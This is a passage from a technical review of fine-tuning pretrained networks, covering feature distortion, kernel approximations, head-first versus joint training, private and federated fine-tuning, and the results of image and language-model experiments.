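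In a second experiment, Dominé and colleagues raised the strengths in one layer after pretraining and lowered them in the other, which left the network's predictions unchanged. They then retrained the whole network on three altered versions of the hierarchy: one in which an item gained a property, one in which the sign of one distinction was reversed, and one in which all the strengths doubled. Networks with unequal layers learned faster and did better than networks with λ = 0.

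The difference is clearest in reversal. With one feature weight b and one head weight v, λ = 0 means v² = b² throughout training. The product vb can then change sign only if both weights pass through zero together, where both gradients vanish. In exact arithmetic the network never gets past that point, while in simulations rounding errors let it escape after a long delay. The free signs in the model of Declèves and colleagues come from the same obstacle.

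Whitened inputs leave no directions outside the span of the training data, so the rescaling experiment is evidence only about the speed of learning, not about predictions far from the training data. Small features can make those predictions worse, just as large ones made them better in the original worked example. If the pretrained feature in that example is ten times smaller, joint training from a zero head predicts 0.046 at (0, 1) instead of 0.36, while the correct value is 0.45. Small features change easily, which helps when the new task needs only some of them but hurts when they are already right.

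## Non-linear networks in theory

Every model so far computes a linear function of its input. Real networks have non-linear units between their layers, and theorists have studied how such networks are fine-tuned in two main ways. Some assume that training moves the weights so little that the network is nearly linear in its weights, though not in its input. Others study small non-linear networks whose training they can follow even when the features change a lot.

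### A deep network as a linear regression

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their values when fine-tuning starts. For weights close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ.

Fitting it to training data is therefore a linear regression. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) takes the place of the input xᵢ, the displacement θ − θ₀ takes the place of the weight vector, and the starting model's error yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀) takes the place of the label. A language model with a hundred million weights and a few thousand examples makes this regression heavily overparameterised. The nearest-fit result for the one-layer model then applies unchanged, and gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights. Its predictions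 are

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r₀.

Here r₀ is the list of starting errors on the training examples, K holds the dot products between the gradients at every pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the dot products between the gradient at x and the gradient at each training input. This dot product is called the neural tangent kernel. An input is now off-span if its gradient is perpendicular to all the training gradients, whatever its direction in the input space.

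For the two-layer linear model the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (B₀x)ᵀ(B₀x′) + ‖v₀‖²xᵀx′.

The first term comes from training the head and the second from training the features. We can test the approximation on the worked example, where the exact answers are known. With feature (0.8, 0.6) and training input (1, 0) labelled 0.6, the correct prediction at (0, 1) is 0.45.

| Starting head | Kernel prediction at (0, 1) | Exact result of joint training |
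|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.190 | −0.539 |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 0.423 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.396 |
| 0.7 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 1.710 | 1.739 |

If the head starts at zero, the second term of the kernel vanishes and the approximation misses all of the distortion. The approximation becomes accurate as the starting head approaches its fitted value of 0.75, because training then changes little. The largest gap in the table, 0.35, is for the head that starts with the wrong sign. A random new head has the wrong sign about half the time, so the approximation can be far off for random heads, the case that started the discussion of feature distortion.

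### When language models fit the kernel picture

Jacot and colleagues (2018) justified the approximation for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, whose kernel doesn't change during training. Pretrained weights are not random, so that result doesn't cover fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for the kernel approximation to hold there. Each training step must change the output by about as much as the first-order expansion predicts, and the gradient of the output must stay close to its starting value.

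They compared two ways of adapting a language model to a classification task. Standard fine-tuning attaches a new output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the old output layer and rewrites the task as filling in a blank. For example, to judge a film review, one adds "This is" and a blank after the review and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

They argue that a very wide pretrained model should already be good at filling in blanks. If its error on the new task goes to zero as the width grows, fine-tuning barely has to change the weights, which stay where the expansion is accurate. They call such a task natural. A task with a randomly initialised head can't be natural, because the head's starting error doesn't shrink as the pretrained model gets wider.

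Experiments on 14 language tasks agreed with this. Kernel regression performed well only in the prompt-based setting, and when it did, the kernel could often describe the course of fine-tuning too. For standard fine-tuning, Malladi and colleagues first fitted the new head with the other layers frozen, expecting this to bring it closer to its final value, but the kernel still did poorly. The approximation therefore seems to need a pretrained output layer that suits the task, and a well-fitted new one is not enough.

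Results on images were somewhat more favourable. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who found that kernel regression came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several image tasks. This suggests that the kernel captures much of what happens in fine-tuning, but a 6-point gap is larger than many of the differences between fine-tuning methods.

The choice of optimiser changes the kernel. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, which early in training moves every weight by about the same amount and uses almost only the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that the matching kernel is the dot product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. The argument for the nearest-fit result then fails, because the sign of a vector in the training span usually lies outside the span. The new kernel describes only early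 training, and they cite concurrent work showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

### The size of the head as well as its accuracy

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato use the kernel to ask why head-first training changes the features less than joint training. Their model has one output score per class, f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features and V is a head with one row per class. Its kernel is the sum of two parts:

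P(x, xᵢ) = (φ₀(x)ᵀφ₀(xᵢ) + 1)·I

F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ

The part P comes from training the head and depends only on the pretrained features. The part F comes from training the features, and Θ is the kernel of the feature map on its own. Let δᵢ be the error on example i, meaning the correct label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) minus the predicted probabilities. A short stretch of training with learning rate η then gives

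change in scores = η Σᵢ (P + F) δᵢ

change in features = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

According to the formulas, features change less after head-only training for two reasons. The errors δᵢ are smaller, as Ren and colleagues had already pointed out, and the head is larger, as Tomihari and Sato add. Doubling V₀ doubles the change in the features but quadruples the effect of that change on the scores, so a large head can correct its scores with small feature changes.

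The argument needs a qualification. With a fixed learning rate, the second formula makes the feature change larger when the head is larger. The advantage appears only for a fixed correction to the scores. With one training example and one output, correcting an error r moves the feature by

r · vΘ / (P + v²Θ).

As the head v grows from zero, this quantity rises until v²Θ = P and then falls, so a larger head protects the features only past that peak. In the worked example, P is 0.64 and Θ is 1, so the peak is at v = 0.8. The formula treats the error as independent of the head's size. That assumption fails in the worked example with a head of 3, which went badly because the error came from the head's size.

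A large head is less harmful in classification, because scaling up all the scores never changes which class has the highest one. Classification also tends to produce large heads. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Once the head classifies most examples correctly, longer head vectors raise those probabilities and lower the loss, so the head grows. Tomihari and Sato found that it grows much more in head-only training than in joint training.

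They offer two explanations for the head's growth. The first is that only the head can change to reduce the loss when everything else is frozen, which is plausible. They also argue that head-only training usually can't classify every example correctly, so the head keeps growing. But if no head separates the classes, the loss has its minimum at a finite head, and growth ends there. Cross-entropy drives the head's size towards infinity when a head can separate the classes perfectly.

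### What happened in RoBERTa

Tomihari and Sato tested these ideas on 13 classification datasets with RoBERTa-base, a Transformer language model. The next table shows their measurements for CB and RTE, two tests of whether one text implies another. Fisher's ratio measures how well the features separate the classes.

| Measurement | CB, joint | CB, head-first | RTE, joint | RTE, head-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
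| Size of the head after training | 0.96 | 24.8 | 0.78 | 31.0 |
| Change in the features | 22.1 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 4.7 |
| Cosine similarity among features (0.997 and 0.996 before) | 0.336 | 0.804 | 0.260 | 0.942 |
| Fisher's ratio (81,400 and 86 before) | 739,000,000 | 6,470,000 | 14,200 | 157 |

Head-only training made the head 26 times larger on CB and 40 times larger on RTE. The joint phase that followed left the head's size unchanged to three digits and changed the features much less than joint training from a random head did. Joint training from a random head separated the classes far more cleanly by Fisher's ratio, so a large change in the features isn't harmful in itself.

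The kernel measurements on CB fit the formulas well. The kernel's F part was about 520 times larger after head-only training than with a random head. The square of the head's growth is about 680, so the head's size alone accounts for most of the increase. Kernel regression reached 86.3% test accuracy with the kernel from after head-only training and 79.8% with the kernel from before it.

Tomihari and Sato also report what share of the change in scores comes from training the features. It was 0.20 with a random head and 1.00 after head-only training, and they read this as a sign of the growing influence of F. However, a converged head would give a share of 1 whatever its size. At the head's optimum, the feature-weighted and unweighted sums of the errors are both zero, so ΣPδᵢ is zero for every input. This is the non-linear counterpart of the condition Bg = 0 in the linear model. The share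 of 1.00 therefore shows that the head had nearly converged, but it is little evidence about the effect of the head's size.

A more direct experiment rescaled the head just before joint training began. On SST-5, film reviews that served as out-of-distribution data, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the heads were random or fitted. Fitted heads gave smaller changes than random heads of similar size, so the head's accuracy and size both seem to matter. The experiment doesn't separate the two completely, because rescaling a classifier also changes its confidence and therefore its errors.

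A large head makes the predicted probabilities extreme, so the model may assign 99% probability to answers that are right far less often. Researchers measure this miscalibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any range of confidence. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on validation data. This is equivalent to shrinking the head after training. The table gives the calibration errors on RTE in percent.

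| Method | Expected error | After temperature scaling | Maximum error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 21.2 | 5.1 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| Head-first training | 21.7 | 5.5 | 64.0 | 13.9 |
| Joint training with LoRA | 11.9 | 6.2 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| Head-first training with LoRA | 18.1 | 5.7 | 40.5 | 18.8 |

Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration, and it corrected the most for head-first training. But joint training without LoRA (which freezes the pretrained weight matrices and trains small additions to them) was almost as badly calibrated on average as head-first training, although its head was 40 times smaller. The size of the head can't be the only source of overconfidence, since a network can also enlarge its features.

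The kernel analysis also covers LoRA. In the linear model, LoRA leaves P the same and multiplies F by a nearly constant factor, because its random starting matrix roughly preserves the dot products between inputs. Consistent with this, LoRA's measured F on CB was about 0.0016 times that of ordinary training with a random head and 0.0021 times with a fitted one.

Tomihari and Sato use their formulas to derive one of Kumar and colleagues' central lemmas, that joint training doesn't change the features of off-span inputs. The derivation works only if the feature map is linear, because Θ(x, xᵢ) is then proportional to the dot product of x and xᵢ. In a deep network, Θ need not be zero for perpendicular inputs, so training can change the features of any input. This is consistent with the small difference Kumar and colleagues measured between how far the features of in-distribution and out-of-distribution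 photographs moved.

Their analysis treats fine-tuning as a single pass of training in the kernel regime, which they call its main limitation. It probably describes the joint phase of head-first training better than joint training from a random head, where similarity among the features falls from 0.997 to 0.336. Malladi and colleagues got poor results with new heads, which is a reason to be cautious in both cases.

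### When pretraining missed a feature

The kernel picture can't represent a network that learns a new feature, because it assumes that the gradients stay fixed. Boursier and Flammarion study the smallest non-linear problem in which the network must do so. The correct output is a sum of m + 1 ReLU units,

y = σ(w₁⋆ᵀx) + … + σ(w_{m+1}⋆ᵀx), where σ(z) = max(0, z),

and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The vectors wᵢ⋆ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The network being fine-tuned has the same form, with a trainable head weight on each unit. Pretraining has found the first m vectors exactly. The last unit starts with a tiny length α and a random direction, like a unit that pretraining left unused.

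#### Why the fitted head is wrong

Suppose one fits the head alone, with unlimited data. One might expect a weight of exactly 1 on each pretrained unit, since these units are perfect. The best weight is instead

1 + 1/(π + m − 1),

as long as the new unit contributes nothing. With m = 20 this is 1.045.

The excess arises because ReLU outputs are never negative. Each unit in the correct model has an average output of about 0.40, so leaving one out makes the predictions too low on average. Raising 20 weights by 0.045 adds about 0.36 to the average prediction, which closes most of the gap and reduces the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.36. In a linear network with the same perpendicular vectors and unlimited Gaussian data, these weights wouldn't rise, because perpendicular linear features are uncorrelated and can't compensate for a missing one.

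Once the new unit has learned its direction, the extra weight on the old units is an error, and the head has to move back to 1. In the second phase of head-first training, the head and the features learn at the same rate, so the errors that move the head back also change the pretrained units, which were already correct. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that head-first training only delays the distortion. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee that training with a fitted head doesn't change perfect features doesn't apply here, because it assumes every feature is present.

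#### Why a fast head works

Two-timescale training refits the head continually while the features move slowly. The old units' head weights return to 1 as fast as the new unit allows, so the pretrained directions have little time to change.

The new unit's tiny starting length α creates a second separation of speeds, between the new unit and the pretrained ones. The fast head compensates for the small length with a weight proportional to 1/α, which multiplies the unit's gradient by the same factor. The gradient also turns a vector of length α through an angle 1/α times as large as it would for a vector of length 1. The new unit's direction therefore changes about 1/α² times faster than those of the pretrained units, which is a factor of a million for α = 0.001. In the limit α → 0, the pretrained units don't move while the new one learns.

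#### The theorem

Boursier and Flammarion prove that in this limit the new unit finds the missing direction. There are constants C, c and m₀ such that, if

- m is at least m₀,
- the number of input dimensions d is at least C m² ln(1/δ), and
- the number of examples n is at least C (d + ln(1/δ)),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the cosine of the angle between the new unit and the missing direction is at least 1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) at every time t after Cm. The test error goes to zero.

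The number of examples needed is proportional to d and doesn't depend on m. Learning all the units from scratch would require at least on the order of m·d examples, because there are m + 1 directions to determine, each with d numbers. In this problem, pretraining reduces both the data the task needs and the training time.

The delay is of order m because the new unit starts with little influence. The old units already account for the average of the missing output, so the best head weight for a new unit pointing in a random direction is only of order 1/m, and the unit's direction changes slowly at first.

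The loss has bad local minima, and the proof avoids them by requiring the new unit to start nearly perpendicular to the old ones and not point noticeably away from its target. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any small set of others, and the condition that d be at least of order m² makes the random starting direction perpendicular enough. The explicit sufficient condition is strict. For m = 20, it allows an overlap with the space of old units of at most 0.026, while a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.2 in 500 dimensions and would reach 0.026 only at about 29,000.

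#### The simulation

Boursier and Flammarion's main experiment uses m = 20, d = 500 and n = 4,000, and it succeeds even though d is well below the dimension the theorem requires. It also goes beyond the theorem by using random Gaussian vectors as the correct vectors, which are neither perpendicular nor of equal length. Two-timescale training used a learning rate of 0.01 for the head and 0.00001 for the hidden layer. The comparison includes L2-SP, which penalizes the squared distance between the weights and their pretrained values.

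| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Damage to old features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | stays high | stops falling at a fixed level | none |
| Joint | near zero | worst of the five | large |
| Head-first | near zero | good early, then rises | about as large as joint |
| Two-timescale | near zero | among the best, but slow | almost none |
| L2-SP on the hidden layer | near zero | among the best, but slow | low |

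The damage was measured by refitting the head to the old task and computing the remaining error. The experiment shows that a network can damage its old features while learning a new one. With head-first training, test loss was lowest after about 160 passes through the data, when the network still hadn't learned the new feature. By 5,000 passes the network had partly learned it, but test loss was higher because the old features had deteriorated.

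The damage is hard to see in the weights. Predictions were already worse when a trained unit's cosine similarity to its original direction was still about 99.7%. For units of length 1, twenty unrelated deviations of this size would add about 0.06 to the mean squared error, a sixth of the 0.36 that remains after head-only training. Studies that compare features before and after fine-tuning only by cosine similarity could easily miss this.

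The 4,000 training examples span all 500 dimensions of the input space, so joint training would recover the correct weights of a linear model exactly. But they can't determine all 10,500 hidden weights of the ReLU network. Distortion therefore requires only that the data leave the weights undetermined, which is much easier to satisfy in a non-linear network, and can occur even when test inputs lie within the training span.

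The same network trained from random weights also reached a training loss near zero, but its test loss was too large to fit on the paper's charts. So the pretrained weights supplied information that the 4,000 examples lacked.

L2-SP did well partly because its penalty applied only to the hidden layer, which suits this problem. A unit that starts near zero can then turn in any direction with almost no penalty and make up for its small length with a large head weight. Penalising the head as well made the results much worse. Boursier and Flammarion also selected the penalty's strength from about a dozen values, and they warn that the method may hinder fine-tuning when the old features need small corrections.

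Two further experiments start from less idealised networks. In one, a network with 100 units instead of 21 behaved in nearly the same way. The other actually pretrained a 100-unit network for a million steps, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples of a task that used ten of the twenty old features and one new one. Two-timescale training and L2-SP again learned the new feature with little damage to the old ones, and two-timescale training did slightly better. Joint and head-first training both damaged the old features, though head-first training now did less damage. Real pretraining made the problem harder, and good results took more data and more passes.

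The theory covers one new feature, noiseless labels and a head that learns infinitely fast. The proof doesn't cover how several new features would interact.

### Noise added for privacy

The standard algorithm for fine-tuning on private data limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. In *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion*, Ke and colleagues model this as gradient flow with continuous random noise.

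The noise breaks the conservation law of the two-layer linear network. If it adds variance σ² per unit of time to every weight, then on average vvᵀ gains σ²·I in that time, while BBᵀ gains d·σ²·I because each row of B contains d noisy weights. So vvᵀ − BBᵀ drifts steadily as the features lengthen. Ke and colleagues show that choosing a different amount of noise for each layer can restore the law on average.

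Noise also removes the protection of off-span features, because it changes B in every direction, including those outside the span of the data. At the sizes Kumar and colleagues consider, joint training exposes about a million weights to noise, compared with 100 for head-only training. Strong noise therefore plausibly favours head-only training.

The theory of Ke and colleagues predicts that joint training reaches the lowest loss with little noise, head-first training with moderate noise, and head-only training with strong noise. Like their condition that favours head-only training, this prediction comes from comparing only upper bounds on the loss, which hold when the training inputs vary equally in all directions. Their experiments on image classifiers used the standard algorithm with equal noise in all layers and ten passes through the data. Head-first training spent five of these passes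 on the head. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Task and noise level | Head-only | Head-first | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet to CIFAR-10, 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | **96.8** |
| Same, 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | **69.9** |
| Same, 0.3 | 61.1 | **66.1** | 53.3 |
| Same, 0.5 | **61.1** | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| Same, 1.0 | **60.4** | 59.8 | 30.9 |
| MobileNet-v3, CIFAR-10 to STL, 0 | 71.1 | 71.3 | **77.0** |
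| Same, 0.5 | 69.3 | **72.0** | 62.0 |
| Same, 5.0 | **67.1** | 65.6 | 43.6 |

The best method changes in the predicted order on both tasks. The margins at the upper threshold are small, and the ResNet-50's 0.3-point gap at a noise level of 0.5 is within the variation between runs. The collapse of joint training is much clearer. A small Transformer was the one exception, because even without noise, head-first training was slightly better than joint training (96.8% against 96.2%).

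Ke and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 that extends the analysis to two-layer ReLU networks and gives upper and lower bounds on the training loss of head-only and joint training. It attributes the distortion to the mismatch between a random head and the pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues did for linear networks, and argues that head-first training reduces it. These bounds depend on an approximation, unlike the upper bounds for linear networks.

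### Which properties carry over

Some properties of the linear model hold for any network with a linear head under gradient flow, and some only in part:

- **Feature changes are driven by head and error.** At every moment, the features change in proportion to the errors passed back through the head. Only the kernel Θ is more complicated, and it can change during training.
- **A converged head leaves the first move to the features.** After full head-only training without a penalty on the head, the head's gradient is zero, so joint training starts by moving only the features.
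- **A perfect fit stops training.** With the squared loss, zero error means zero gradient in every layer. Cross-entropy never reaches zero error, so training continues.
- **The nearest exact fit** holds in the kernel regime, with distance measured in the space of all the weights.
- **A faster head protects the features.** Boursier and Flammarion prove this for two-layer ReLU networks under their assumptions.

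Other properties depend on linearity:

- **Frozen off-span features.** Training can change the features of any input in a non-linear network.
- **The full conserved matrix.** With ReLU units between the layers, only its diagonal entries stay constant.
- **Enough data in every direction settles the answer.** A ReLU network can have undetermined weights even when the inputs span the whole space.
- **Interchangeable rotations.** In the linear model a new head can undo any rotation of the rows of B. If a ReLU follows B, it generally can't, so a rotation can destroy features that the linear model would count as intact.
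- **Independent features stay independent.** Perpendicular linear features are uncorrelated on Gaussian inputs, but ReLU features are not, so a head fitted to an incomplete set gives even the correct features the wrong weights.

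## Tests on image classifiers

According to the theory, when the pretrained features are good and the test images differ a lot from the training images, joint training from a random head should do worse than head-only training, and fitting the head first should close most of the gap. Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on real networks in the same 2022 paper that contains their theorems.

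### Ten shifts

"Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" reports results for classifiers trained on six image collections and tested on ten others that differ from them in a known way. In Living-17, for example, the training images for the category "bear" show black bears and sloth bears, and the test images show brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 is built the same way from broader categories, such as fruit and insects. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, paintings and clip art. FMoW consists of satellite images, with North America used for training and Africa and Europe for testing. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were tested on four collections: ImageNetV2, which imitates the original collection procedure, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) and ImageNet-A (photographs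 that fool standard classifiers).

The pretrained network was a ResNet-50 in most cases and a vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, for ImageNet. For DomainNet and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions. The other networks were trained on unlabelled pictures. For both joint training and head-first training, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates (three on ImageNet) and picked the one with the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. All figures except those for ImageNet are averages of three runs.

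Average in-distribution accuracy was 85.1% for joint training, 82.9% for head-only training and 85.7% for head-first training. Average out-of-distribution accuracy was 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%, in the same order.

| Trained on | Tested on | Joint | Head-only | Head-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
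| Entity-30 | other subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | other species | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | average of the four variants | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

(The last head-first figure follows from the reported average over all ten.)

Head-only training beat joint training on eight of the ten shifts, but most of its average advantage came from three of them. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for 60 of the 69 points that separate the two methods in total. On the other seven shifts, head-only training was ahead by only about one point on average. All three large gaps came from CLIP networks, so the 2022 evidence for a large effect comes mostly from one kind of pretraining. Head-first training did at least as well as joint training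 on all ten shifts.

In distribution, joint training was more accurate than head-only training on five of the six collections, as the linear model predicts. On the sixth, DomainNet, which has a small training set, joint training reached 84.5% and head-only training 89.4%. Head-first training was less accurate in distribution than joint training only on FMoW (51.8% against 56.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may not be good for FMoW.

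### Testing the conditions

The lower bound in the theorem holds at every moment of joint training, so stopping early should not avoid it. Kumar and colleagues gave both methods an unfair advantage by choosing their settings, including the learning rate and stopping point for joint training, on the out-of-distribution test data. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for joint training and 67.1% for head-only training, so most of the gap remained. FMoW was again an exception, with joint training rising from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtaking head-only training.

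When joint and head-first training had both reached an in-distribution accuracy of 97.2% on CIFAR-10, accuracy on STL was 81.8% for joint training and 90.2% for head-first training. Higher in-distribution accuracy alone therefore does not explain head-first training's advantage out of distribution.

The theorem also requires good features and a large shift, so head-only training should lose its advantage without them. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues used a network pretrained with an older version of the same method, which had 10% lower accuracy on ImageNet. Joint training was then more accurate than head-only training both in distribution (96% against 92%) and out of distribution (71% against 66%). The shift is small on CIFAR-10.1, whose images are very similar to the training images, and joint training beat head-only training there by almost ten points.

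Finally, they compared several remedies on Living-17, including anchoring and side-tuning. Anchoring applies the L2-SP penalty to every layer except the head. Side-tuning freezes the pretrained network and trains a second one beside it.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 |
| Joint | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Joint, weights anchored | 97.1 | 80.0 |
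| Joint, head 10 times faster | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Head-only | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| Head-first | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Every remedy helped, and the faster head closed 60% of the gap between joint and head-only training. In the linear worked example, a head ten times faster removed about four fifths of the off-span error, a roughly similar effect. The 0.4-point lead of head-first over head-only training is within the variation between runs. In a repeat of the experiment with CLIP networks, head-first training fell slightly short of head-only training out of distribution, scoring 77.0% against 78.6% with a ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% with a ViT-B/16. Joint training scored 67.3% and 81.5%, respectively. The joint phase of head-first training therefore did little harm in these tests, but it didn't reliably add out-of-distribution accuracy.

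Each of these comparisons kept the images and pretrained weights the same and changed the training procedure, so the differences in accuracy are effects of the procedure. It is harder to say which part of the procedure caused them. Fitting the head first lowers the error at the start of joint training, but it also makes the head larger, as Tomihari and Sato measured in a language model, and is usually combined with smaller steps. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for joint training, but from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the joint phase of head-first training. They also used random crops and flips only for joint training. Neither difference is likely to explain the large gaps, because joint training did worse without the crops and flips, and they report that the comparisons were not very sensitive to the learning rate. The experiments show that starting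 from a fitted head helps, but they do little to show whether it helps for the reason given in the theorem.

### How far the features moved

To examine the mechanism more directly, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during training. The linear model predicts no movement for an input that is entirely off-span. The next table compares the small difference they found on Living-17 with the results for three other datasets.

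| Collection | Joint, in-distribution | Joint, out-of-distribution | Ratio | Head-first, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0.0019 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 0.85 | 0.0003 |
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 0.89 | 0.0011 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 1.15 | 0.0057 |

The distances that features moved are in the predicted order on every dataset except FMoW, where the features of images from Africa and Europe moved further than those from North America. FMoW is also the dataset on which early stopping let joint training overtake head-only training. Even if feature distortion is the main reason joint training does worse than head-only training, it is a poor explanation of joint training's worse performance on FMoW.

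The ratios near 1 are consistent with the linear model because a photograph of a polar bear shares most of its visual content with photographs of other bears, so it is not entirely outside the training span. If movement were proportional to the length of an image's in-span part, a ratio of 0.89 would put about 79% of its squared length inside the span and 21% outside. But the measurement is a weak test of the mechanism, because this assumption can fit almost any ratio below 1, and even a ratio above 1 if the new images have larger components in the directions that changed.

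Average distance also includes changes that don't matter in the theory. If training rotated all the features together, every image's features would move a long way, but a refitted head would undo the change. And distances are hard to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of the features.

The head-first column is better evidence. Fitting the head first reduced the movement by a factor of about 9 on FMoW, 17 on Living-17 and 1,000 on DomainNet. It did little to reduce movement in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation. The image experiments look different, probably because the fitted heads were already good and training stopped when validation accuracy peaked.

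### Fine-tuning a shared model

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, such as hospitals. Each owner, or client, trains a copy, and a server averages the copies. A client may then fine-tune the shared model on its own data, which often makes the model worse on other clients' data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refitting the head before joint training prevents this. Here the head comes with the shared model instead of being new, but it suits the average client rather than the one doing the fine-tuning.

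They use the linear model to explain the problem. All clients share a perfect feature map B⋆ with perpendicular rows of length 1. Client i's ideal head consists of a common part u and a weight λ on one further feature that only this client uses. The shared model starts with B⋆, the head u and zero weight on the individual features. One step of joint training at learning rate η changes shared feature j to

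b_j + ηλu_j · (client i's own feature).

Joint training mixes one client's peculiarity into the shared features. Head-first training fits λ exactly, so the error is then zero and the features don't change, as in the perfect-feature result of Kumar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues state as a theorem that head-first training ends with a global loss (the average over all clients) no higher than that of joint training after one step.

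As printed, the theorem can't hold for every learning rate. If η is close to zero, joint training barely changes the shared model, whose global loss is 0.50λ². With C clients, a head fitted to client i has a global loss of λ²(1 − 1/C), which is 0.95λ² for 20 clients. A single joint step moves the weights a fraction s = η(1 + ‖u‖²) of the way to client i's solution. Head-first training has the lower global loss only when s > 1, that is, when the step overshoots. At s = 1 the two methods arrive at the same function.

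This is because the theorem assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, so the local data span every direction and determine the answer completely. The calculation shows how shared features become mixed, but not why the mixing should hurt other clients. A second theorem is more realistic because it gives each client its own kind of input, but it covers only values of λ below an unspecified threshold.

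The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. After federated training, each client fine-tuned the model for 15 passes through its data. The table gives average accuracy on each client's own test data and on the other clients' data. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C contain corrupted pictures, with a different corruption for each client. Digit5 contains digits from five sources, CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and CelebA contains faces.

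| Collection | Own data: joint | Own data: head-first | Others' data: joint | Others' data: anchored | Others' data: head-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 54.5 | 63.6 | 44.2 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR100-C | 20.1 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 25.4 |
| Digit5 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 67.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| DomainNet | 64.9 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| CheXpert | 76.2 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| CelebA | 90.6 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 83.3 |

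Head-first training did better than joint training on the other clients' data in every row, by more than nine points in all but CheXpert. Anchoring the weights came within about two and a half points of head-first training on five of the six collections. The comparison leaves out head-only training, so it doesn't show how much the joint phase contributed. When the clients differed in which CIFAR-10 categories they had, no method helped much. Accuracy on other clients' data was 16.7% for joint training and 17.7% for head-first training, probably because a client that has hardly seen a category can't learn to preserve it.

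Chen and colleagues then ruled out the possibility that head-first training does better simply because it fits the local data less closely. They used a technique that pushes the training loss back up whenever it falls below a chosen level, and held both methods at losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Head-first training still did better on other clients' data at every level. They also swapped the labels of some digit classes, differently for each client, so that clients disagreed about the correct answers. With 20% of labels swapped, accuracy on other clients' data was 68.8% for joint training and 83.1% for head-first training. With 50% swapped, the accuracies were 56.2% and 72.3%.

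### Shortcuts

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) repeated three of the 2022 comparisons with the same types of pretrained ResNet-50. It measured how much the features changed using centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of distance. CKA compares how similar the features of pairs of images are before and after training. It equals 1 if the features haven't changed, and rotating or rescaling them all together doesn't affect it.

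| Collection | Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | 95.4 | 87.5 | 0.68 |
| | Head-only | 91.4 | 81.9 | 1 |
| | Head-first | 94.4 | 86.8 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | Joint | 76.1 | 45.2 | 0.61 |
| | Head-only | 89.1 | 80.1 | 1 |
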